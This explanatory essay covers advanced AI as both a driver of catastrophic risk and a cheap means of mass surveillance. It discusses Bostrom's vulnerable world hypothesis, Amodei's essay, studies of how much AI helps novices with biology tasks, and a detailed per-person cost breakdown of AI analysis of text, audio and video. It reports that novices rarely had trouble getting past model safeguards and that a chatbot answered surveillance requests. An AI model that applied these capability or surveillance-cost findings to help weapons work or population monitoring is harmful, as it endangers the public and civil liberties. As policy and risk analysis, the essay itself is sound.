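# Advanced AI as a source of catastrophic risk and as a means of mass surveillance

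## The argument that AI creates both the need and the means for surveillance

Advanced artificial intelligence may enable individuals and small groups to cause harm on a scale that once required a state or a team of experts. It also makes it affordable to monitor whole populations to prevent such harm, because it does the watching, listening and reading that governments used to pay people to do.

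Much of the debate goes back to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published in *Global Policy* in 2019. The paper treats AI only as a means of surveillance, not as a reason for it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Luckily, a real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and this has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine. In Bostrom's example,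 secrecy would eventually fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and no government could round up all the glass, metal and batteries in its territory.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

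The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands. States lack the surveillance and means of interception to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when their vital security interests are at stake. People act from a wide range of motives. Most want things like money, status and comfort, but a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they had to sacrifice a great deal. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

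Some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes arise from the incentives of states, for instance when a new weapon gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. The case for mass surveillance rests mainly on the Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

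Even a tiny apocalyptic residual could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, and in the easy-nukes case each of them might destroy a city without needing to coordinate with the others.

Deterrence works by making the punishment for a crime outweigh the gain. It does not stop someone who accepts ruin or death, so Bostrom judges it inadequate here even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. Changing people's minds would not help much either. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many willing people a given black ball would require. These figures can be reproduced by assuming that the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range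 of three to six orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which changes the outcome only if the threshold falls within that interval. The probability of this is about 10 per cent for a range of three orders and 5 per cent for a range of six.

When a technology's ingredients are everywhere, the only option left is preventive policing, which means finding and stopping people before they act. Bostrom calls for a state able to intercept anybody who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Some vulnerabilities would also need strong global governance, since a pandemic could start in a single state that declined to watch its citizens.

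### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a four-step system he calls the High-tech Panopticon to show what very intensive preventive policing might look like. The name comes from a prison design in which a guard could be watching any inmate at any moment.

1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It uploads encrypted video and audio continuously. Wearers may take it off only where other sensors cover the space, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
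2. AI algorithms interpret the stream in real time and classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
3. When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer decides what to do: speak to the wearer and ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. An arrest may follow if the wearer ignores repeated warnings.

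The sketch includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts, the system can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian vocabulary as a reminder of the full range of uses such a system could have.

Bostrom also writes that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to around US$140 a year, the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not estimate when the cost might fall that far. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be almost US$1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of world output at purchasing-power parity and somewhat over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. He adds that at that price the system might pay for itself through savings on ordinary crime.

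Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance, one about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Readers often take the paper as a call to build such surveillance, but he treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and declines to say whether more surveillance would be desirable all things considered. He briefly lists a few downsides, including despots safe from rebellion and citizens who grow guarded and conventional because everything is on the record, and otherwise leaves the downsides aside as already well known. So the paper establishes at most one consideration in favour of surveillance, without weighing it against the downsides.

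In Bostrom's sketch, AI's role is limited to sorting billions of feeds so that human officers see only a small share of them. The main threat he uses to justify the system is do-it-yourself biotechnology. He also mentions AI as a possible danger, but one created by powerful actors, such as rival developers who race to launch a superintelligent machine before it is safe. He does not present it as a technology that would let an ordinary malcontent kill large numbers of people.

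### When the analyst is also the threat

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, addresses that further step. It starts from the observation that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. Exceptions such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs for years before the FBI caught him, are rare.

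Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern. A sufficiently capable model could guide an average person through a long technical process over weeks or months and help when something went wrong, much as technical support does with a faulty computer. In Bostrom's terms, the danger rises if more members of the apocalyptic residual become able to act, even if the residual itself does not grow.

Studies of uplift test how far this has already happened. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have AI help. Because a would-be attacker without AI still has search engines and textbooks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks, but results across such studies, compared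 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), are mixed. Even so, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts.

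Amodei's other fear in the essay concerns governments. He expects powerful AI to be able to read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and to list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never openly said so. In the US, he thinks, recording every conversation held in public would require no hacking and probably wouldn't violate the constitution. People used to be protected because nobody could sort through so much talk. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems enable authoritarian rule, likewise finds that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. General-purpose systems can help too. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), researchers put 55 direct requests for surveillance guidance to a general-purpose chatbot and got usable answers to 33, including on profiling individuals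 and writing monitoring code.

Amodei then connects the two fears, writing that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions but that an overreaction to that risk could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. An earlier overview of AI misuse from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, makes the same connection in a scenario where surveillance that really is necessary against rogue users of dangerous AI undergoes "mission creep" and ends in totalitarianism. Amodei has a stake in the issue because his company sells the technology and would prefer some remedies to others. Still, the tension he describes does not depend on his good faith, and he includes AI companies among the actors to watch.

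Amodei and Bostrom agree on much of the danger but propose different responses. Bostrom sees a reason to build up surveillance. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance with AI a bright red line and says he worries more about large actors seizing power than about small ones causing destruction. He proposes to stop attackers mainly through laws, safeguards inside the models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and better defences against disease. The disagreement depends partly on who controls access to the dangerous ability. Bostrom's argument is strongest once the knowledge has spread and the materials are in every household. Amodei writes as though people must still get much of that ability from a few companies, which can refuse to provide it.

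That holds best for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, when their makers run them on their own servers and can see and block requests. It holds much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how they are used. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarizes the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. If these models come to offer the same help as guarded ones, the world moves closer to the one Bostrom imagined, because the means of causing mass destruction would already be widely available.

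### More tempting, more effective, more dangerous

The argument that AI strengthens the case for mass surveillance because it makes attacks easier and monitoring cheaper conflates three questions: whether AI makes surveillance more tempting to those who decide on it, more effective at preventing catastrophe, and more dangerous in itself.

Governments are more tempted by mass surveillance when they fear a catastrophe and when monitoring costs little, and AI can both increase the fear and lower the cost. Bostrom describes two ways in which a society might arrive at near-total monitoring. It could adopt it gradually for convenience, or a visible threat could scare states into a crash programme, with a public willing to see many innocent people locked up for each real plotter. He also argues that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system takes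 years to build, so a cautious government might want one ready in advance and mostly switched off. He concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, which he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that capabilities which make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Even if this is true and the threat is not real, people could be just as frightened as they would be in a vulnerable world, and could adopt the same surveillance.

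Whether surveillance works depends, as Bostrom notes, on how long an attack takes to prepare, how observable the steps are, and whether they look different from lawful activity. He thinks a state making full use of 2019 technology could already handle a considerable share of Type-1 cases, but he reports no test of this judgement. AI could make surveillance more or less effective. Better software may pick out more suspicious behaviour, but a novice with a private AI tutor may no longer need the teachers and accomplices who might have reported him. The required standard is also severe, since a system that stopped nine in ten of the 8,000 potential city-destroyers mentioned above would leave 800.

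A surveillance system can fall well short of that standard and still be an effective tool of repression. A government that wants to frighten its opponents doesn't need to find every one of them, and mistakes may even help it, since people who can't tell what will get them into trouble tend to keep quiet. Surveillance could therefore become much more dangerous while remaining nearly useless against the rare attacker. Nielsen calls Bostrom's answer an extreme solution and doubts that its benefits would outweigh its harms. But he is struck by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals compared with the East German Stasi, given how much more they know. He asks whether people could instead design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves everyone at least as free as today.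 He doesn't propose a design, but suggests that few people have seriously tried to create one.

Surveillance may also radicalise some people, which would make it less effective. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom in the same journal, Milan Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed set of people. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it, and that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalise more, even when the intentions are good. His model case is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien invasion of Earth. A fictional case cannot show how large the effect is, but if the effect exists, a surveillance system has to catch some plotters just to offset those it creates.

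## How AI lowers the barrier to mass harm

### Motive and ability

The fear that technology will put mass destruction within an individual's reach is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to remove these obstacles and allow what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", in which anyone with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe.

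Besides knowledge, an attacker needs manual skill, discipline and the persistence to get past failures. Building on Joy's article, Amodei argues that people with this ability rarely have the motive. His exceptions, besides Kaczynski, are Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent because, according to Amodei, even they could not make or obtain one.

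Besides giving novices this ability, Amodei writes, AI could enable experts to do more harm than before. His most extreme example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Mirror organisms could spread unchecked because other organisms might be unable to digest them. A report that accompanied a 2024 warning letter from prominent scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades, and Amodei thinks a far more capable AI might shorten that time. Preventing attacks by watching people is harder with novices than with experts, because trained virologists are few and most work in institutions that know them, while a novice with AI's help could be anybody.

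### Would violent people go to the trouble?

Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that people who want to kill may never use AI for a biological attack, even if a model could help them carry one out. Such an attack could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and has little in common with the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for that, even with an AI to guide them.

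Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed loners can change for any reason or none, and some attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. The objection also doesn't account for ideological terrorists, who may put a lot of time and effort into an attack, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. Advances in biology might make attacks more selective, which would add another motive. And it would take only one person who wants to kill as many people as possible. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk when the chances add up over millions of people and a few years.

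The reply is stronger against the claim that nobody would try than against the claim that very few would. The hijackers were patient, but they belonged to an organisation that trained and paid for them, and a lone actor has no such support. One attacker is enough, but we need numbers to judge whether to expect that attacker in five years or in five hundred.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose one person in a million would cause mass death if they could. In a world of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people, the same figure as in Bostrom's argument. If 1 in 10,000 of these people has the ability, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.8. If AI raises the capable share to 1 in 100, the expected number becomes 80.

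If each willing person's ability is independent of the others', an expected number of 0.8 people who are both willing and able means a chance of about 55 per cent that at least one exists. If the expected number is 80, there are almost certainly dozens.

Every input here except the size of the world's population is a guess. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is not based on a survey or count. Nobody has measured what share of willing people is capable, with or without AI, and the two shares above only illustrate the arithmetic. "Capable" also covers a wide range, since one person may have a 90 per cent chance of carrying out an attack and another a 1 per cent chance.

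The objection about patience fits into the same calculation. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of the willing would persist with a project that takes months:

| Share of the willing who are capable | Expected attackers if all would persist | Expected attackers if 1 in 100 would persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (before AI) | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 100 (with AI) | 80 | 0.8 |

Impatience makes the danger a hundred times smaller in both rows, but AI still multiplies it by a hundred. The objection is therefore much more relevant to how large the risk is than to whether AI increases it. It could also weaken over time, because a better AI assistant might shorten the project or do more of the tedious work.

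The calculation depends heavily on the hundredfold rise in the share of people capable of mass harm. Uplift experiments can at least test whether increases of that size are realistic.

### Novices at a computer

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such a test measures only the model's own performance, and a novice using the model may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

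The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues put novices and models together. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and worked on written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each of them worked under one condition, usually on a single long task. The most demanding tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of biology problems, AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds; in plain accuracy the gain is a little over threefold.)

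Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, the two groups scored similarly, at 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it. The researchers had given every participant the key paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped most. If so, some of AI's benefit on the other sets came from faster searching.

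On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with AI also outscored the experts. On a test of practical virology, for example, they scored 0.277, against 0.222 for experts and 0.051 for novices with only the internet. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices could have used the tools more effectively.

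The models' safeguards did not seem to get in the way much. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, but the finding gives no reason to think that refusals held the novices back.

### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about biology is very different from doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off.

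For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of their five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic code: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring RNA. The participants received safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

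Four of the 77 participants with AI finished the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

Few of those involved expected this result. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Hong and colleagues report the survey's forecasts as 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The forecasters overestimated both the effect of AI and how well novices would do without it.

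With so few successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Given how rarely the internet group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The main result rules out the dramatic effect that some people feared from mid-2025 models, but it does not show that those models were useless.

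Other measures mostly favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

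If AI multiplied the capable share in the calculation above by 1.4, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.8 to about 1.1. The threefold gain in the computer-based study would raise it to about 2.7, still far below 80.

But these ratios may not carry over to a real attack. Because 6.6 per cent of people succeeded without AI, the trial could not have shown more than about a 15-fold gain, even with a perfect assistant. In a harder project, where almost no novice succeeds unaided, a small absolute improvement could be a much larger multiple. A real attack could also be harder than the trial. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project without attracting attention.

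### The dispute over tacit knowledge

One explanation for the laboratory result is that the work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Someone can read how to keep cells free of contamination and still contaminate them. On this view, AI provides the information people lack but not the practical skill.

Some evidence from the trial supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching somebody do a procedure conveys things that text cannot. Participants who used the models more did not do better in cell culture. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

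In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND offered another explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose suitable materials and a suitable method before doing anything by hand, and AI should have been good at this because it only requires analysis. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked. A lack of manual skill had looked like the main obstacle because, according to the original records, 56 people had requested the correct materials and only 12 had completed the task. However, many of the 56 had requested several items, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones.

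This raises the apparent success rate of the manual part from 12 in 56 (21 per cent) to 12 in 29 (41 per cent). The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and handle poorly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

The 41 per cent figure is an upper estimate, as they acknowledge, because the people who chose badly might have failed in the laboratory as well. The 29 were probably also more careful or more able than the rest. Better advice on paper does not guarantee a completed experiment, as the gap between the two trials of mid-2025 models shows. Still, the reanalysis makes the laboratory result much less reassuring about the present. Every model in the trial is now more than a year old, and part of what looked like a lasting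 human limitation was a fault in the software.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), another group at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose failures no manual describes takes years. They judge that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience to prevent them. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, including high-school pupils, compete in iGEM, a contest to engineer biological systems.

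The trial partly supports their view. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But students on degree courses and iGEM teams have working equipment, and teachers and colleagues to ask when something goes wrong, whereas a novice planning an attack would be working in secret. Even with a fully equipped laboratory, more than nine in ten participants in each group of the trial failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks.

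Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire. They disagree about whether an attacker needs it, and about whether AI can now supply enough of it. The first question depends on details of particular weapons that neither side can responsibly publish, so outsiders can do little to settle it. Researchers could settle much of the second by repeating the laboratory trial with current models.

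### What developers and governments report

At about the same time as the laboratory trial, Amodei's company, Anthropic, reached a more worrying conclusion. He writes that its measurements as of mid-2025 showed its models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and that it therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. He thinks models without safeguards are close to being able to help someone with a scientific or technical degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. A doubling is within the range that Hong and colleagues found plausible, so the two findings do not contradict each other. But company studies have tended to be small. Zhang and colleagues, whose review includes Anthropic's trials, mention sample sizes of 8 to 10 people.

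In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). This difficulty with DNA design resembles the weakness that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the mid-2025 models. AISI also cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

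Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their method, in some cases to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general-purpose coding agents can recreate such tools from the limited information available. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which would make withholding a tool a less effective safeguard.

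Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, discussed AI in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest concern about misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he said this had not yet happened. He worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on AISI and other agencies.

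McCallum was describing a possibility, and the reports of his speech give no measurement to compare with the trials. He did offer evidence that some people with violent intentions turn to AI. MI5 has caught potential attackers using it to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. As far as the reports show, they used it to get better at familiar kinds of attack and did not switch to biology, which is roughly what we would expect if the objection about patience and preference were right. The evidence from companies is similarly unclear. Anthropic flagged five cases of biological work with potential weapons applications between December 2025 and August 2026, but did not claim that the users meant harm.

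### Cyberattacks

Amodei writes that AI-assisted cyberattacks have already occurred on a large scale, including in espionage by states, and he expects AI to become the main way of conducting cyberattacks.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. The organisations were meant to use it to secure their own software. The restriction does not show how much more a novice could achieve with the model, whereas the biology trials set out to measure how much more novices could achieve with AI.

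Finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software has usually required specialists. But public databases list many known flaws, and organisations are often slow to fix them, so an attacker with AI help may not need to find a new one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

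Amodei nevertheless worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, certainly on the scale of a pandemic, and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up. A pathogen harms people directly and spreads on its own, and the response requires detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. A cyberattack kills people only indirectly, by disrupting systems they depend on, such as hospital equipment or a city's power supply. Operators can often disconnect an affected system, run it by hand or restore it from a backup. Defenders can also use AI to write a fix for a flaw, then send it to every affected computer within hours.

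This advantage depends on people installing the repairs. Much of the equipment in power stations, waterworks and hospitals is old, and its makers may no longer support it. AI can speed up attacks on these systems without speeding up their defence. An attack that shut down several essential services for weeks could kill many people.

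## What it costs to have AI watch, listen and read

Governments could collect information cheaply long before they could examine it cheaply. A camera or telephone tap can record around the clock, but until recently a person had to watch or listen to the recordings, and that person's time was the main expense. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible, and that AI now makes mass spying possible. AI can answer questions about video footage asked in ordinary language.

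### When watching took people

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much labour it used to take to watch people closely. By the usual estimates, it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in 1989, though some historians give a lower figure for informers. In a country of about 16.4 million people, that was roughly one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants, or one for every 60 if informers are included. Even so, the Stasi could follow only a small part of the population closely.

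Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, worked out what it costs American investigators to follow one suspect, based on an FBI agent's pay and benefits of about $131,000 a year, or $50 an hour. Covertly following a suspect's car takes five cars, so that one is in position whichever way the driver turns, and costs $275 an hour. With a radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car, two agents in one car can follow it for about $105 an hour. At $131,000 per employee, a government with as many staff per inhabitant as the Stasi would spend over $700 a year on each inhabitant, before paying any informers.

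Agents only have to attach a GPS device and later remove it. Over 28 days it costs $240, or $0.36 an hour, while the five cars would cost $184,800. Phone companies could supply a phone's location without any agents in the field, so the price depended more on the company's fees than on labour. Sprint charged $30 a month, or $0.04 an hour, but T-Mobile charged $100 a day.

The 28 days come from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which the police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for that long. Five of the nine justices thought such lengthy tracking violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for four weeks cost so much that the police rarely did it.

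Bankston and Soltani turned this observation into a rule. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the old one did, it removes a practical protection of privacy, and courts should replace that protection with a legal one. GPS tracking over 28 days meets this test because it costs about 1/300 as much as using a beeper, whereas beepers do not, since they cost a little under half as much as covert pursuit by car. The rule matches the Supreme Court's decisions, which had allowed beepers on public roads in the 1980s. But Bankston and Soltani derived it partly from those decisions, so the match is weak evidence for it. They also admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

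The fall in cost also increased the number of people an agency could follow. At the time of the *Jones* ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Following 3,000 people covertly on foot or by car would take 15,000 agents on duty at any moment, and the FBI had 13,785 in all. Round-the-clock coverage would take about 50,000 agents working 50-hour weeks.

These estimates leave out equipment and the work of reviewing what the devices record. An agent who follows a car sees whom the driver meets and can judge whether it matters, whereas a GPS device only records coordinates that somebody has to study. An agency can study them for 3,000 suspects, but if it tracked 300 million people, it would have to ignore almost everything it collected. At $50 an hour, Bostrom's US$140 per person would pay for less than three hours of an agent's time a year.

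### What AI analysis costs per person

AI companies charge by the token, the unit in which their models process data. A token of English text is about four characters long, and the companies convert images and sound into tokens at set rates. The cost of analysing one person's data for a year is:

*Annual cost per person = tokens per day × 365 × price per token*

Suppose processing a million tokens costs $0.10. If someone sends and receives 20,000 tokens of text a day, or roughly 15,000 words, processing all of it costs about $0.73 a year. Processing 16 hours of video a day, at one frame a second and 250 tokens a frame, costs about $526 a year. Video is 720 times as expensive as text under these assumptions, so whether mass surveillance is affordable depends on the kind of data being processed.

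For text, the assumed price is realistic. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens of input for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its GPT-6 range. A newer OpenAI price list includes a 40 per cent discount for customers who can wait up to eight hours for results. This discount lowers the annual cost to $0.44. The model's answers are charged at $0.50 per million tokens, so 1,000 tokens of answers a day would add $0.18 a year.

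For video, the assumed number of tokens is too high and the assumed price is too low. Current Gemini models convert each frame into 70 tokens at the default setting, according to Google's *Media resolution*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the cheapest of them for video, at $0.25 per million tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. At one frame a second, processing 16 hours of video a day costs $368 a year. Sound adds 25 tokens a second, which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite processes for $0.30 per million, or $158 a year.

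| What the model processes each day | Tokens per day | Cost per year | Cost per year if results can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20,000 | $0.73 | $0.44 |
| 16 hours of sound | 1.44 million | $158 | $79 |
| 16 hours of video, one frame every ten seconds | 403,200 | $37 | $18 |
| 16 hours of video, one frame a second | 4.03 million | $368 | $184 |

The lower prices are useful to a government that wants to go through yesterday's messages, but much less useful for interrupting an attack that has already begun.

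Continuous video and sound together cost $526 a year, the same as the first rough estimate for video alone. This is about 9 cents an hour, close to the 10 cents that the Florida branch of the American Civil Liberties Union gives for analysing video with Gemini. An hour of an FBI agent's time costs more than 500 times as much. The difference far exceeds the tenfold fall in cost in Bankston and Soltani's rule, although they applied the rule only to location tracking and left communications and data mining to later work.

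The cost depends heavily on how much detail the task requires. Google recommends the 70-token setting for recognising most actions and a 280-token setting for reading text or seeing small details. Bostrom's imagined system assesses people from their hand movements and the objects near them, so it might need the finer setting. That would raise the cost of video alone to $1,472 a year. One frame every ten seconds would show where someone is and roughly what they are doing, but it could miss two people exchanging a package.

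Speech is much cheaper to monitor if software removes the silence and transcribes the rest. According to Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, the internet company charges $0.000513 a minute, or about 3 cents an hour, to run an open-weight speech-recognition model. At that price, transcribing three hours of conversation a day from a microphone costs about $34 a year, and processing the transcript with GPT-6 Luna adds little more than a dollar. Ten minutes of phone calls a day would cost less than $2 a year. Prices vary widely between suppliers, and the cheapest transcription in OpenAI's *Pricing* costs about six times as much as Cloudflare's.

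### Cameras on walls and falling prices

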